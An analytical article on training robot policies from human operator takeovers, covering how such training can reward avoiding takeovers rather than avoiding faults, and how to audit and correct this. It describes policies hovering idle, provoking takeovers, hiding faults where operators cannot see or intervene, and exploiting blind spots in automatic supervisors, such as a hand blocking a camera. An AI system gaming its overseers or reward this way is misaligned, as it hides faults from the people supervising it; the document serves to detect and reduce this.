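An operator can take over before a robot causes harm, whereas a rater usually sees a language model's output only after the model has produced it. A robot that makes a visible mistake during training may therefore do no damage, even if its policy learns the wrong behavior.

Takeovers can also show the robot what to do instead. A thumbs-down indicates that the user was unhappy with the chatbot's reply, but not how the chatbot should have dealt with the failed booking. An operator who lifts the cup over the edge of the shelf shows the arm how to succeed. This may matter a great deal if training leads to persuasion or avoidance mainly when the system can't succeed honestly. The advantage depends on the quality of the correction, which was often poor in Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, and an emergency stop provides no correction.

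The timing of a takeover also makes the mistake easier to locate during training, because it points to the last few seconds, while a rater's verdict covers a whole answer or clip.

Robots trained by people also face less optimisation pressure. A reward model can score as many outputs as engineers can generate, so training has many chances to find its errors. Luo and colleagues' arm took at most 12,000 steps under a real operator, which left little opportunity to find an unusual way of avoiding takeovers. This protection disappears if engineers replace the operator with a neural network. The Atari agent took 16 million frames to find a blind spot in its automatic supervisor.

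Finally, a robot arm has fewer ways than a language model to influence the person watching, because it can only move and can't invent a quotation or argue that a trip is a bad idea. Physical tasks also tend to reveal false success. If the gripper only appeared to grip a cup, the cup stays on the table when the arm moves away. Hidden damage is an exception, since a cracked cup can sit on a shelf for weeks before anyone picks it up and notices the crack.

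## What is known from robots in service

Most robot-learning systems that developers have described since late 2024 reward completed tasks rather than the absence of takeovers. They use takeovers mainly as examples of how to recover from a mistake. But some still train the policy to imitate whatever it did while nobody stepped in.

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which learns tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. In ARMADA, from Yu and colleagues, an automatic detector calls for an operator. *SOP* (2026) describes a fleet of ten two-armed AgiBot robots that share one policy. SOP can train that policy with either HG-DAgger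 or RECAP, the method behind π\*0.6.

| System | Robot operation without a takeover | Does training use the task outcome? | Who judges the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π\*0.6 | Earns nothing by itself | Yes | People |
| HIL-SERL | Earns nothing by itself | Yes | A classifier trained on the operator's examples |
| ARMADA | Imitated | No | – |
| SOP with HG-DAgger | Imitated | No | – |
| SOP with RECAP | Earns nothing by itself | Yes | Not stated |

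### Rewarding the finished task

For π\*0.6, people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each attempt loses one point for every step before the last, and many more if it fails. An arm that hovers until time runs out therefore gets the lowest possible score, whether or not anyone interrupts it.

The labels determine which faults training can remove. In one experiment, Amin and colleagues counted a T-shirt as folded only if its collar faced up. The policy often got this wrong at first, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no takeovers, it succeeded 97% of the time. If nobody had checked the collar, the labels would have provided no signal for correcting it.

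Takeovers have a smaller role. During training, RECAP labels each action by whether it was better than expected, and later uses the "better" label to get actions of that kind from the policy. It always labels the operator's corrections as better. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes good corrections, and they point out that taking over is disruptive and that operators can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the corrections were often poor. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same method to humanoid robots for shops and also always treats corrections as good.

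HIL-SERL replaces the human labels with a classifier. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. The classifier learns from camera images to tell the two groups apart, usually with over 95% accuracy, and gives a reward only when it classifies the task as complete. Jianlan Luo led the work on both HIL-SERL and RLIF, but HIL-SERL has no takeover penalty. Its policies succeeded in every test, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training.

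A policy could also learn to produce images that the classifier wrongly accepts, much as the simulated hand learned to block the camera's view of the object. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of the HIL-SERL classifier's mistakes where needed.

A robot rewarded for the outcome of a task can get credit when an operator rescues it, which would encourage it to provoke takeovers. Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL operators against repeatedly using long takeovers that end in success, because these make the value estimates too high.

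### Imitating what nobody interrupted

ARMADA adds everything the robots did to the original demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate the mixture. Its detector measures how far an attempt has strayed from the most similar demonstration. It would probably catch a hovering arm, since it accounts for timing and raised a false alarm over a slow grasp that succeeded. But it misses some failures, including some when the robot is hanging up a mug, and these can enter the training data as examples to follow.

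Even so, over three rounds the success rate rose by about 26 percentage points on average and the takeover rate fell by about 23. Many of the remaining failures came from errors in estimating how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues doubt that corrections alone can fix these errors. If a takeover penalty were added, the policy could well learn to avoid takeovers in these cases, since it can't easily learn to do the task better.

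Unlike the original HG-DAgger, SOP's version trains on the periods without a takeover together with the corrections. It still did best in tests of the tasks themselves, succeeding 94% to 98% of the time across grocery restocking, laundry folding and box assembly. Treating the absence of a takeover as approval can evidently work well when the policy starts from about 160 hours of robot data and trains under supervision for only three hours. It may work less well over months of operation with less attentive operators.

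Later studies used larger fleets. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) combines takeovers with a reward for task outcomes on 16 robots and reports an average success rate of 95% over eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses up to 96 robots and no additional expert actions, so its training can't rely on operators demonstrating recoveries.

*Res-HIL* (2026) still uses RLIF's idea, in that the timing of takeovers helps shape the reward. It trains only small corrections to a fixed policy learned by imitation, which should limit how idle the robot can become, much as the prior policy does in RIFT.

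### Choosing a policy by its takeover rate

Engineers can select for policies that avoid takeovers even if takeovers are not part of the reward. They usually produce many versions of a policy and choose one to release. If they choose the version with the fewest takeovers, they favour versions whose faults operators miss or tolerate, as well as versions with fewer faults.

Suppose a company trains ten versions of the cup arm. Each version's takeover rate is its fault rate multiplied by the share of its faults that lead to a takeover. Fault rates differ by about 20% between versions, and the shares differ by a factor of about two (standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8 on a logarithmic scale). If the two vary independently, the version with the fewest takeovers will typically have 72% fewer takeovers than an average version, but only 7% fewer faults.

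If the company then starts each round with ten new versions of the last winner, with the same spread, takeovers are down by 98% after three rounds and faults by 20%. Faults could even increase if the changes that hide them also cause them. For example, a faster arm may drop more cups and give the operator less time to react.

Choosing among ten versions is still a much weaker search than reinforcement learning, which can try thousands of small changes. Choosing among them is also harmless if the versions differ mainly in how often they make mistakes.

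Published comparisons show that systems can rank differently by takeover rate than by success rate. Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks with a real robot arm.

| System | Human takeover rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

Between HIL-SERL and AutoSERL, the system with fewer takeovers also succeeds less often. On towel folding, UniIntervene++ had a human takeover rate of zero but failed 15% of the time. Every system except HIL-SERL has software that helps the robot recover, so people need to take over less often. These results are therefore not evidence that the policies learned to avoid takeovers. But a release rule based on human takeovers would count the software's help as part of the policy's own performance.

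*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller mismatch between takeover rate and success. In a simulated bowl-placing task, the paper's method had a takeover rate of 27.4% in training and succeeded in 90% of tests without an operator. A rival method had a slightly lower takeover rate, 26.2%, but succeeded in only 76.7% of tests. Results varied so much between runs that the difference in success could be due to chance.

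### What counts as a takeover

In self-driving tests, the number of reported takeovers depends heavily on the reporting rules and on what companies tell their drivers. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report a takeover if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control at once. Takeovers to end a test run did not count. Two companies with identical software could report very different numbers if one told drivers to step in at the first doubt and the other told them to wait until danger was clear.

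Robot developers also measure human intervention in different ways. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the share of steps under human control, averaged over attempts. The company Figure AI counted how often a person had to pause or reset its robot in a shift. A single ten-minute rescue counts once under Figure AI's measure but could account for most of the human control that *ReF-HIL* measures.

In HIL-SERL, the operator intervenes often at first and deliberately less as the policy improves. Part of the fall in takeovers during training therefore comes from the procedure itself.

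### Public claims of long runs

Amin and colleagues report that π\*0.6 made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. In separate tests of quality and speed, its success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. The speed measure, throughput, counted only successful attempts per hour.

Those tests allowed 200 seconds for each espresso. At that pace, 13 hours is enough for 234 attempts, and a 10% failure rate would mean about 23 failed drinks. The long run shows that the robot can keep going, but the separate tests are much better evidence of how well it makes coffee.

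*SOP* reports that laundry folding and box assembly ran for more than 36 hours "without degradation". The success rates again come from separate tests. The throughput figure in *SOP* is less informative than the one for π\*0.6 because it counts every attempt that ends, including failures and timeouts, and leaves out the time people spend resetting the scene. A robot that failed an attempt every 50 seconds would have a throughput of 72 attempts an hour, twice that of a robot that folded a shirt properly every 100 seconds.

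Figure AI set separate targets for quality and takeovers when its robots loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant. According to the company's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human pauses or resets during a shift. Assembly Magazine gives the target for a full cycle as 84 seconds, which allows about 343 cycles in an eight-hour shift. A robot could load parts wrongly in three of them and still meet both targets.

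These were goals, not results. The reported totals are more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts. BMW Group confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months. At three parts per cycle, the totals imply about 150 seconds of operation per cycle. This is well above the target, but the hours may include time spent waiting for the production line, so the robot was not necessarily slow.

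Figure AI also livestreamed three humanoid robots taking turns to sort packages, at first for eight hours and eventually for at least 24. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* relays the company's claim of about three seconds per package, roughly human speed. The reporter watched part of the stream and saw the robots sort correctly, with a couple of exceptions. humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes criticism from the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who noticed packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt.

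At three seconds per package, 24 hours is enough time for 28,800 packages, so a 1% error rate would mean 288 mistakes. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to count errors over a known number of packages. The visible mistakes show that faults can occur during a long run, but they would be a sign of takeover avoidance only if training on takeovers, or selecting policies by them, had made such mistakes more common.

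### Why there are no documented cases

There appears to be no documented case of a robot in service learning to avoid takeovers. One likely reason is that few robots have had a strong incentive to do so, assuming most developers reward completed tasks.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A takeover is recorded automatically, but a fault that nobody stops is recorded only if somebody inspects the result. Suppose 2% of the cup arm's uninterrupted attempts crack a cup on the far side. After 10,000 such attempts, there are about 200 cracked cups, none of them in the takeover log. An engineer who inspected 20 randomly chosen cups would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a crack, and would need to inspect about 150 for a 95% chance.

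To establish takeover avoidance, an engineer who found cracked cups would also have to show that training or selection had made hidden cracks more common, for instance by inspecting the work of an earlier version of the policy. Someone who finds a cracked cup weeks later is unlikely to trace it to the robot, and a company that does has little commercial reason to publish the finding.

The lack of reports is stronger evidence against the problem when the next stage of work checks the result. A badly placed sheet-metal part is likely to cause trouble at the welding machine, and a package with its barcode facing the wrong way may fail to scan. People would soon notice these faults even if the operator never stepped in.

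## How takeover avoidance can be detected and reduced

Suppose an engineer records each of two versions of the cup arm making 1,000 supervised attempts to place a cup. The operator takes over only in faulty attempts, and someone inspects every cup afterwards.

| | Version one | Version two |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a fault | 200 | 120 |
| Faults that led to a takeover | 160 | 30 |
| Faults that nobody stopped | 40 | 90 |
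| Takeover rate | 16% | 3% |
| Share of faults the operator caught | 80% | 25% |

Version two looks five times as good by takeover rate. It makes fewer mistakes, but the operator misses more than twice as many. If the operator had still caught 80% of the mistakes, the takeover rate would have fallen only to 9.6%, so the rest of the drop comes from the lower catch rate.

An audit like this needs detailed records. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends logging the periods before, during and after a takeover separately, and recording the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed and the outcome. An episode counts as assisted if a person helped at any point, even if the robot finished alone.

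### Reviewing a random sample

Inspecting every cup is rarely practical, but reviewing a random sample of the episodes without a takeover can reveal the same problem. In version one, 40 of the 840 such episodes (4.8%) contain a fault, compared with 90 of 970 (9.3%) in version two. Reviewing 300 from each version would turn up about 14 faulty episodes in version one and 28 in version two. Chance can shift these counts by several episodes, so the difference would be statistically significant only a little over half the time. With 500 episodes per version, it would be significant about 80% of the time.

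If reviewers find no faults in 300 episodes, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of 300 episodes without a fault would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 faults in 10,000 silent episodes.

This bound assumes the episodes are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind, so treating them as independent understates the uncertainty. In the extreme case, a bent gripper affects either every episode in a shift or none. Then 300 clean episodes from three shifts count as only three independent observations, and up to 63% of shifts could be faulty. Reviewers should therefore spread their sample over many shifts.

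The bound also assumes that reviewers can recognise a fault. The grading format in *RoboGrade* (2026) lists harmful events such as drops, spills and damage. It also allows the answer "can't tell", which is right when, for example, the far side of a cup is out of view. If reviewers find no faults but can't tell in 10 of the 300 episodes, the sample could contain as many as 10 faults, and the upper bound rises from 1% to between 5% and 6%.

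Episodes with a takeover are a different problem because nobody knows how they would have ended without it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives a range. If *k* of *n* episodes have a known fault and *m* others end in a takeover with an unknown outcome, the share that would have gone wrong without the operator lies between k/n and (k + m)/n. That is 4% to 20% for version one and 9% to 12% for version two. The ranges overlap, so even an engineer who reviews every silent episode can't tell which version makes fewer mistakes on its own, unless they know that every takeover was necessary.

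### Testing without the operator

An unsupervised evaluation can settle that question, because every episode runs to its end and the score depends on task performance. Pronovost and colleagues tested each policy twice, once without the operator to measure success and once with the operator to measure takeovers. For the cup arm, faults would appear in 20% of version one's unsupervised episodes and 12% of version two's, so version two would be the better choice for a robot that works alone. If the robot will stay under supervision, the engineer also needs the review of silent episodes, because the unsupervised test doesn't measure how many faults the operator would miss.

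Unsupervised evaluation, in which no operator can take over, is the best test for policies that hover or provoke takeovers, because nobody finishes the task for them. It also counts errors made at moments when taking over would have been hard, but it misses any fault the scorer can't see.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) endorses a protocol in which the team writes down the success criteria before the test, has someone who didn't write them do the scoring, and mixes the policies within one session without revealing which is running. This blind mixing also helps when an operator is present. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) points out that it spreads changes in lighting, wear and operator attention about equally over all the policies. If the operator still catches only 25% of version two's faults without knowing which version is running, fatigue or growing trust is an unlikely explanation.

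Such tests need many episodes. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points after 10 episodes and 10 points after 100. The engineer would need about 330 episodes of each version to reliably distinguish a 12% fault rate from a 20% one.

Partial scores can help explain a failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that a policy that stays frozen and one that completes 90% of the task both have a success rate of zero. *The Gaussian Is Enough* therefore also scores the share of milestones a robot reaches, such as picking up a part, seating it and tightening a ring around it. An arm that hovers instead of moving the cup would reach no milestones, while one that drops the cup at the shelf would reach most of them. *Beyond Binary Success* also provides a statistical test that can stop once there is enough evidence, which cut evaluation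 effort by up to 70%.

### Extra sensors and planted faults

A second reviewer who watches the same video as the operator may catch problems the operator overlooked, but not a crack on the far side of a cup. Finding the crack takes information from another source, such as a camera behind the shelf, a force sensor or an inspection by hand. *LEAF* (2026) gives its evaluator such privileged information so the evaluator can log each trap a robot falls into and each subgoal the robot completes, undoes or restores. Engineers should keep at least one such sensor out of training, because a policy trained with a sensor can learn its blind spots, as the Atari agent did with its automatic supervisor.

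Engineers can test how often the operator catches faults by making the arm commit known faults at random moments and counting how many lead to a takeover. Suppose they plant 40 faults like those version two makes, and the operator catches 10. The estimated catch rate is 25%, so 30 takeovers for real faults suggest that the robot made 30/0.25 = 120 real faults. With only 40 planted faults, the catch rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, which puts the number of real faults between about 75 and 210.

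If the engineers had reused version one's catch rate of 80%, they would have estimated only 38 faults. They therefore need to plant new faults for each version, modelled on its recent mistakes. This method can't measure the catch rate for types of fault that nobody thought to plant, and operators who know about the test may watch more closely than usual. The engineers also have to keep the planted faults out of the training data, because any that the operator missed would look like acceptable behaviour.

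### Comparing easy and hard moments

Engineers can check whether a policy errs at moments when it is hard for an operator to take over by comparing its fault rates at those moments and at moments when taking over is easy. For example, taking over might be easy while the arm carries a cup through open space and hard while it presses the cup against the shelf.

| Policy | Fault rate, easy moments | Fault rate, hard moments |
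|---|---|---|
| Before training on takeovers | 2% | 6% |
| After training on takeovers | 1% | 8% |

The difference between 1% and 8% is weak evidence by itself, because contact with the shelf is also difficult for the robot. The change from the earlier policy is better evidence, since faults became rarer where the operator could step in and more common where they couldn't. For a stronger test, the engineers could improve the controls to make taking over during contact easy, then retrain the policy. If faults at the shelf then decline, the difficulty of taking over probably contributed to them.

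This comparison does not detect idle policies, or faults that are equally common at both kinds of moment. It also works only if someone can see the faults.

### Staying close to the prior policy

RIFT, the method of Pronovost and colleagues, penalises takeovers but also charges the policy for departing from its prior policy. It works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the prior policy. Hold it fixed at first while the value function learns, which took 200,000 of 2.5 million steps for the lunar lander.
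2. Run the policy until the attempt ends or the operator presses the emergency stop.
3. Store each step with a reward of −1 if the operator stopped the robot there and 0 otherwise. Record a stop as a truncation.
4. Update the policy towards giving each action a probability proportional to π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/ω). Here Q is the expected total of stop penalties and later charges for departing from the prior policy π₀.
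5. Repeat until the policy performs acceptably.

Pronovost and colleagues suggest that training could stop once the takeover rate falls below a threshold. That would make the takeover rate the measure of success again, so an unsupervised test is a safer stopping rule.

In practice, they found that the prior policy's exact probabilities made training unstable. They replaced them with a narrow bell curve around its usual action a₀, which for the lander gives a charge per step of

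0.2 · ‖a − a₀‖²

where each component of an action lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the cup arm used the same setting. If the prior policy would move the arm at 0.5 and the new policy keeps it still, each step costs 0.05. Over a long attempt with γ = 0.99, that adds up to about 5, or five times the penalty for a takeover. Setting a cup down slightly too fast, with a difference of 0.1 for five steps, costs only 0.01.

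RIFT is therefore good at preventing idleness but poor at preventing small faults that the operator misses or has no time to stop. It also preserves unnoticed faults in the prior policy. If the demonstrations taught the arm a grip that cracks cups on the far side, the operator doesn't notice and so doesn't take over, while RIFT penalises any gentler grip for departing from the prior policy. The takeover penalty still discourages the policy from provoking takeovers.

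The weight ω sets the balance between the two penalties. Pronovost and colleagues used 0.001 for the lander and 0.01 for their two simulated animals and walkers. They found that the best value falls as takeovers become more informative, but warn that a very small value may require much more data. With human operators, engineers could try several values, each ten times the last, and choose the one whose policy performs best without supervision. Choosing the value with the fewest takeovers would favour small values, including the one with which the arm in the earlier example placed only 3% of its cups.

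### Scaling the penalty by disagreement

The penalty in HACO, the method of Li and colleagues, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the car's action and the person's. If the first number in an action is steering and the second is acceleration, the formula gives these penalties:

| Car's action | Person's action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes gently (0, −0.2) | Brakes hard (0, −1) | 0 |
| Accelerates (0, 0.5) | Steers (0.5, 0) | 1 |
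| Accelerates (0, 0.5) | Brakes hard (0, −1) | 2 |
| Creeps forward (0, 0.01) | Drives on (0, 1) | 0 |

The first row shows the late takeover that the formula was meant to handle. The car gets no penalty for braking correctly, so driving becomes less risky relative to staying parked.

As the last row shows, the formula doesn't account for the size of an action, so a car that barely moves gets no penalty when an impatient supervisor takes over and drives on. HACO's incentive to keep moving has to come from its value function. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at intersections, because supervisors usually rescued the car by slowing it down.

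The graded penalty reduces one cause of idleness and still discourages the policy from provoking takeovers. It doesn't penalize faults that the operator misses or can't stop, because it applies only when there is a takeover. Huang and colleagues kept the formula and added an adjustable weight for the takeover penalty, but no weight can penalize a fault that goes unnoticed. They also treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the car is driving as people expect.

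The formula also needs a correction to compare with, so it can't work with an emergency stop. Corrections in manipulation tasks were often worse than the robot's own actions, and in those cases the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

### Labels for success and progress

A separate label for task success lets the reward favor doing the task over merely avoiding takeovers. In the earlier robot arm example, the operator takes over in 5% of careful attempts, 40% of rough ones and none of the hovering ones. If every careful or rough attempt without a takeover places the cup, and a placed cup adds 1 to the reward while a takeover subtracts 1, then careful placing averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, rough placing averages 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and hovering averages 0. Hovering would score highest only if the penalty for a takeover were more than 19 times the reward for a placed cup.

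Success labels also need a safeguard so that the policy doesn't get credit for successes that depended on an operator. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one from a system called TORL-VLA, whose value function doesn't credit the policy's earlier actions with a success that followed a takeover. But if the value function counts nothing after a takeover, the robot loses all later reward when it is interrupted, which is the same hidden penalty that comes from recording a stop as the end of the task.

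A progress label measures how much of the task is complete. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed people recordings of a robot making tea, some with deliberate faults. One group of 18 estimated progress from 0 to 100 at regular intervals, while another group of 18 rated the robot's performance on the same scale. The table gives the average scores at the last step.

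| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made the tea correctly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Went back for the stirrer after a few turns | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Dropped the cup at the start | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The rating of 91.0 for the failed attempt suggests that people were judging the robot's latest movement by itself. Progress estimates showed that failure and stayed flat while the robot stirred with nothing in its gripper, so they could reveal a policy that keeps moving without advancing the task. But they hardly differed between a dropped cup and a carefully placed one, while the ratings did. Collecting both would cover more faults, and people took no longer to estimate progress than to give ratings.

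Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest using progress to detect reward hacking but didn't train a robot on it. A policy trained this way might earn reward by going back and forth. Suppose the reward at each step is the change in progress, and an arm gains 0.3 by lifting a cup, then loses it ten steps later by putting the cup back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the arm still comes out about 0.03 ahead, because the later loss is discounted more. Rewarding γ times the new progress minus the old progress removes this advantage, since the terms then cancel over any such loop.

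Both kinds of label discourage idleness. They can also penalise errors made when taking over is hard, because the labeller can judge those errors afterwards, but neither helps with a crack that the labeller can't see.

### A bonus for takeovers

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, has a task reward and no takeover penalty. Its two value functions, or critics, differ only in the bonus *b* for steps under human control:

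- Task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′), where *b* is 0 if the robot is in control

The policy follows the optimistic critic, with a small incentive to imitate the operator's actions. Both targets use the task critic to estimate future value, so the bonus does not carry back to earlier steps.

With a single critic, the takeover bonus could greatly raise the estimated value of the mistakes that lead to takeovers. Suppose a bad grip leads to a takeover ten steps later, the operator stays in control for 20 steps, and the bonus is 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, the bonuses are worth 9.1 when the takeover begins and 8.2 at the moment of the bad grip. If putting the cup on the shelf is worth 1, the bad grip appears about eight times as valuable as completing the task.

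In a small grid world, Teegavarapu and colleagues saw a single critic overvalue every square the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. On simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew. The separation isn't perfect. A neural network tends to give similar values to similar situations, so some of the bonus can spread to steps that resemble a takeover.

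The separated critics address provoked takeovers. Leaving out the takeover penalty also removes the direct incentive for the other three outcomes, and hovering earns no reward if the task reward requires a finished job. But the task reward then has to detect the faults that matter. If that reward comes from a camera that can't see the far side of the cup, the policy can still learn a grip that cracks cups there.

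### Using audit results in training

None of these changes penalises a fault that both the operator and the task reward miss. Engineers can penalise some of these faults by reviewing a random sample of episodes and adding the results to the training data. In the opening example, reviewers check 300 of version two's 970 silent episodes, so a fault in any silent episode has a 31% chance of being in the sample. If every fault they find carries a penalty of 970/300, or about 3.2, the average penalty for an unstopped fault is 1, the same as for a takeover. The policy then gains nothing on average by replacing faults the operator stops with faults the operator misses or can't stop in time, as long as the reviewers can see them. If the reviewers also count hovering as a fault, the same penalty discourages idleness.

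With only about 28 faults in the sample, this signal would be noisy. It also takes people's time, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that fewer takeovers can coincide with more human oversight overall. The next audit has to use new episodes and should include at least one check that the policy has never trained on.
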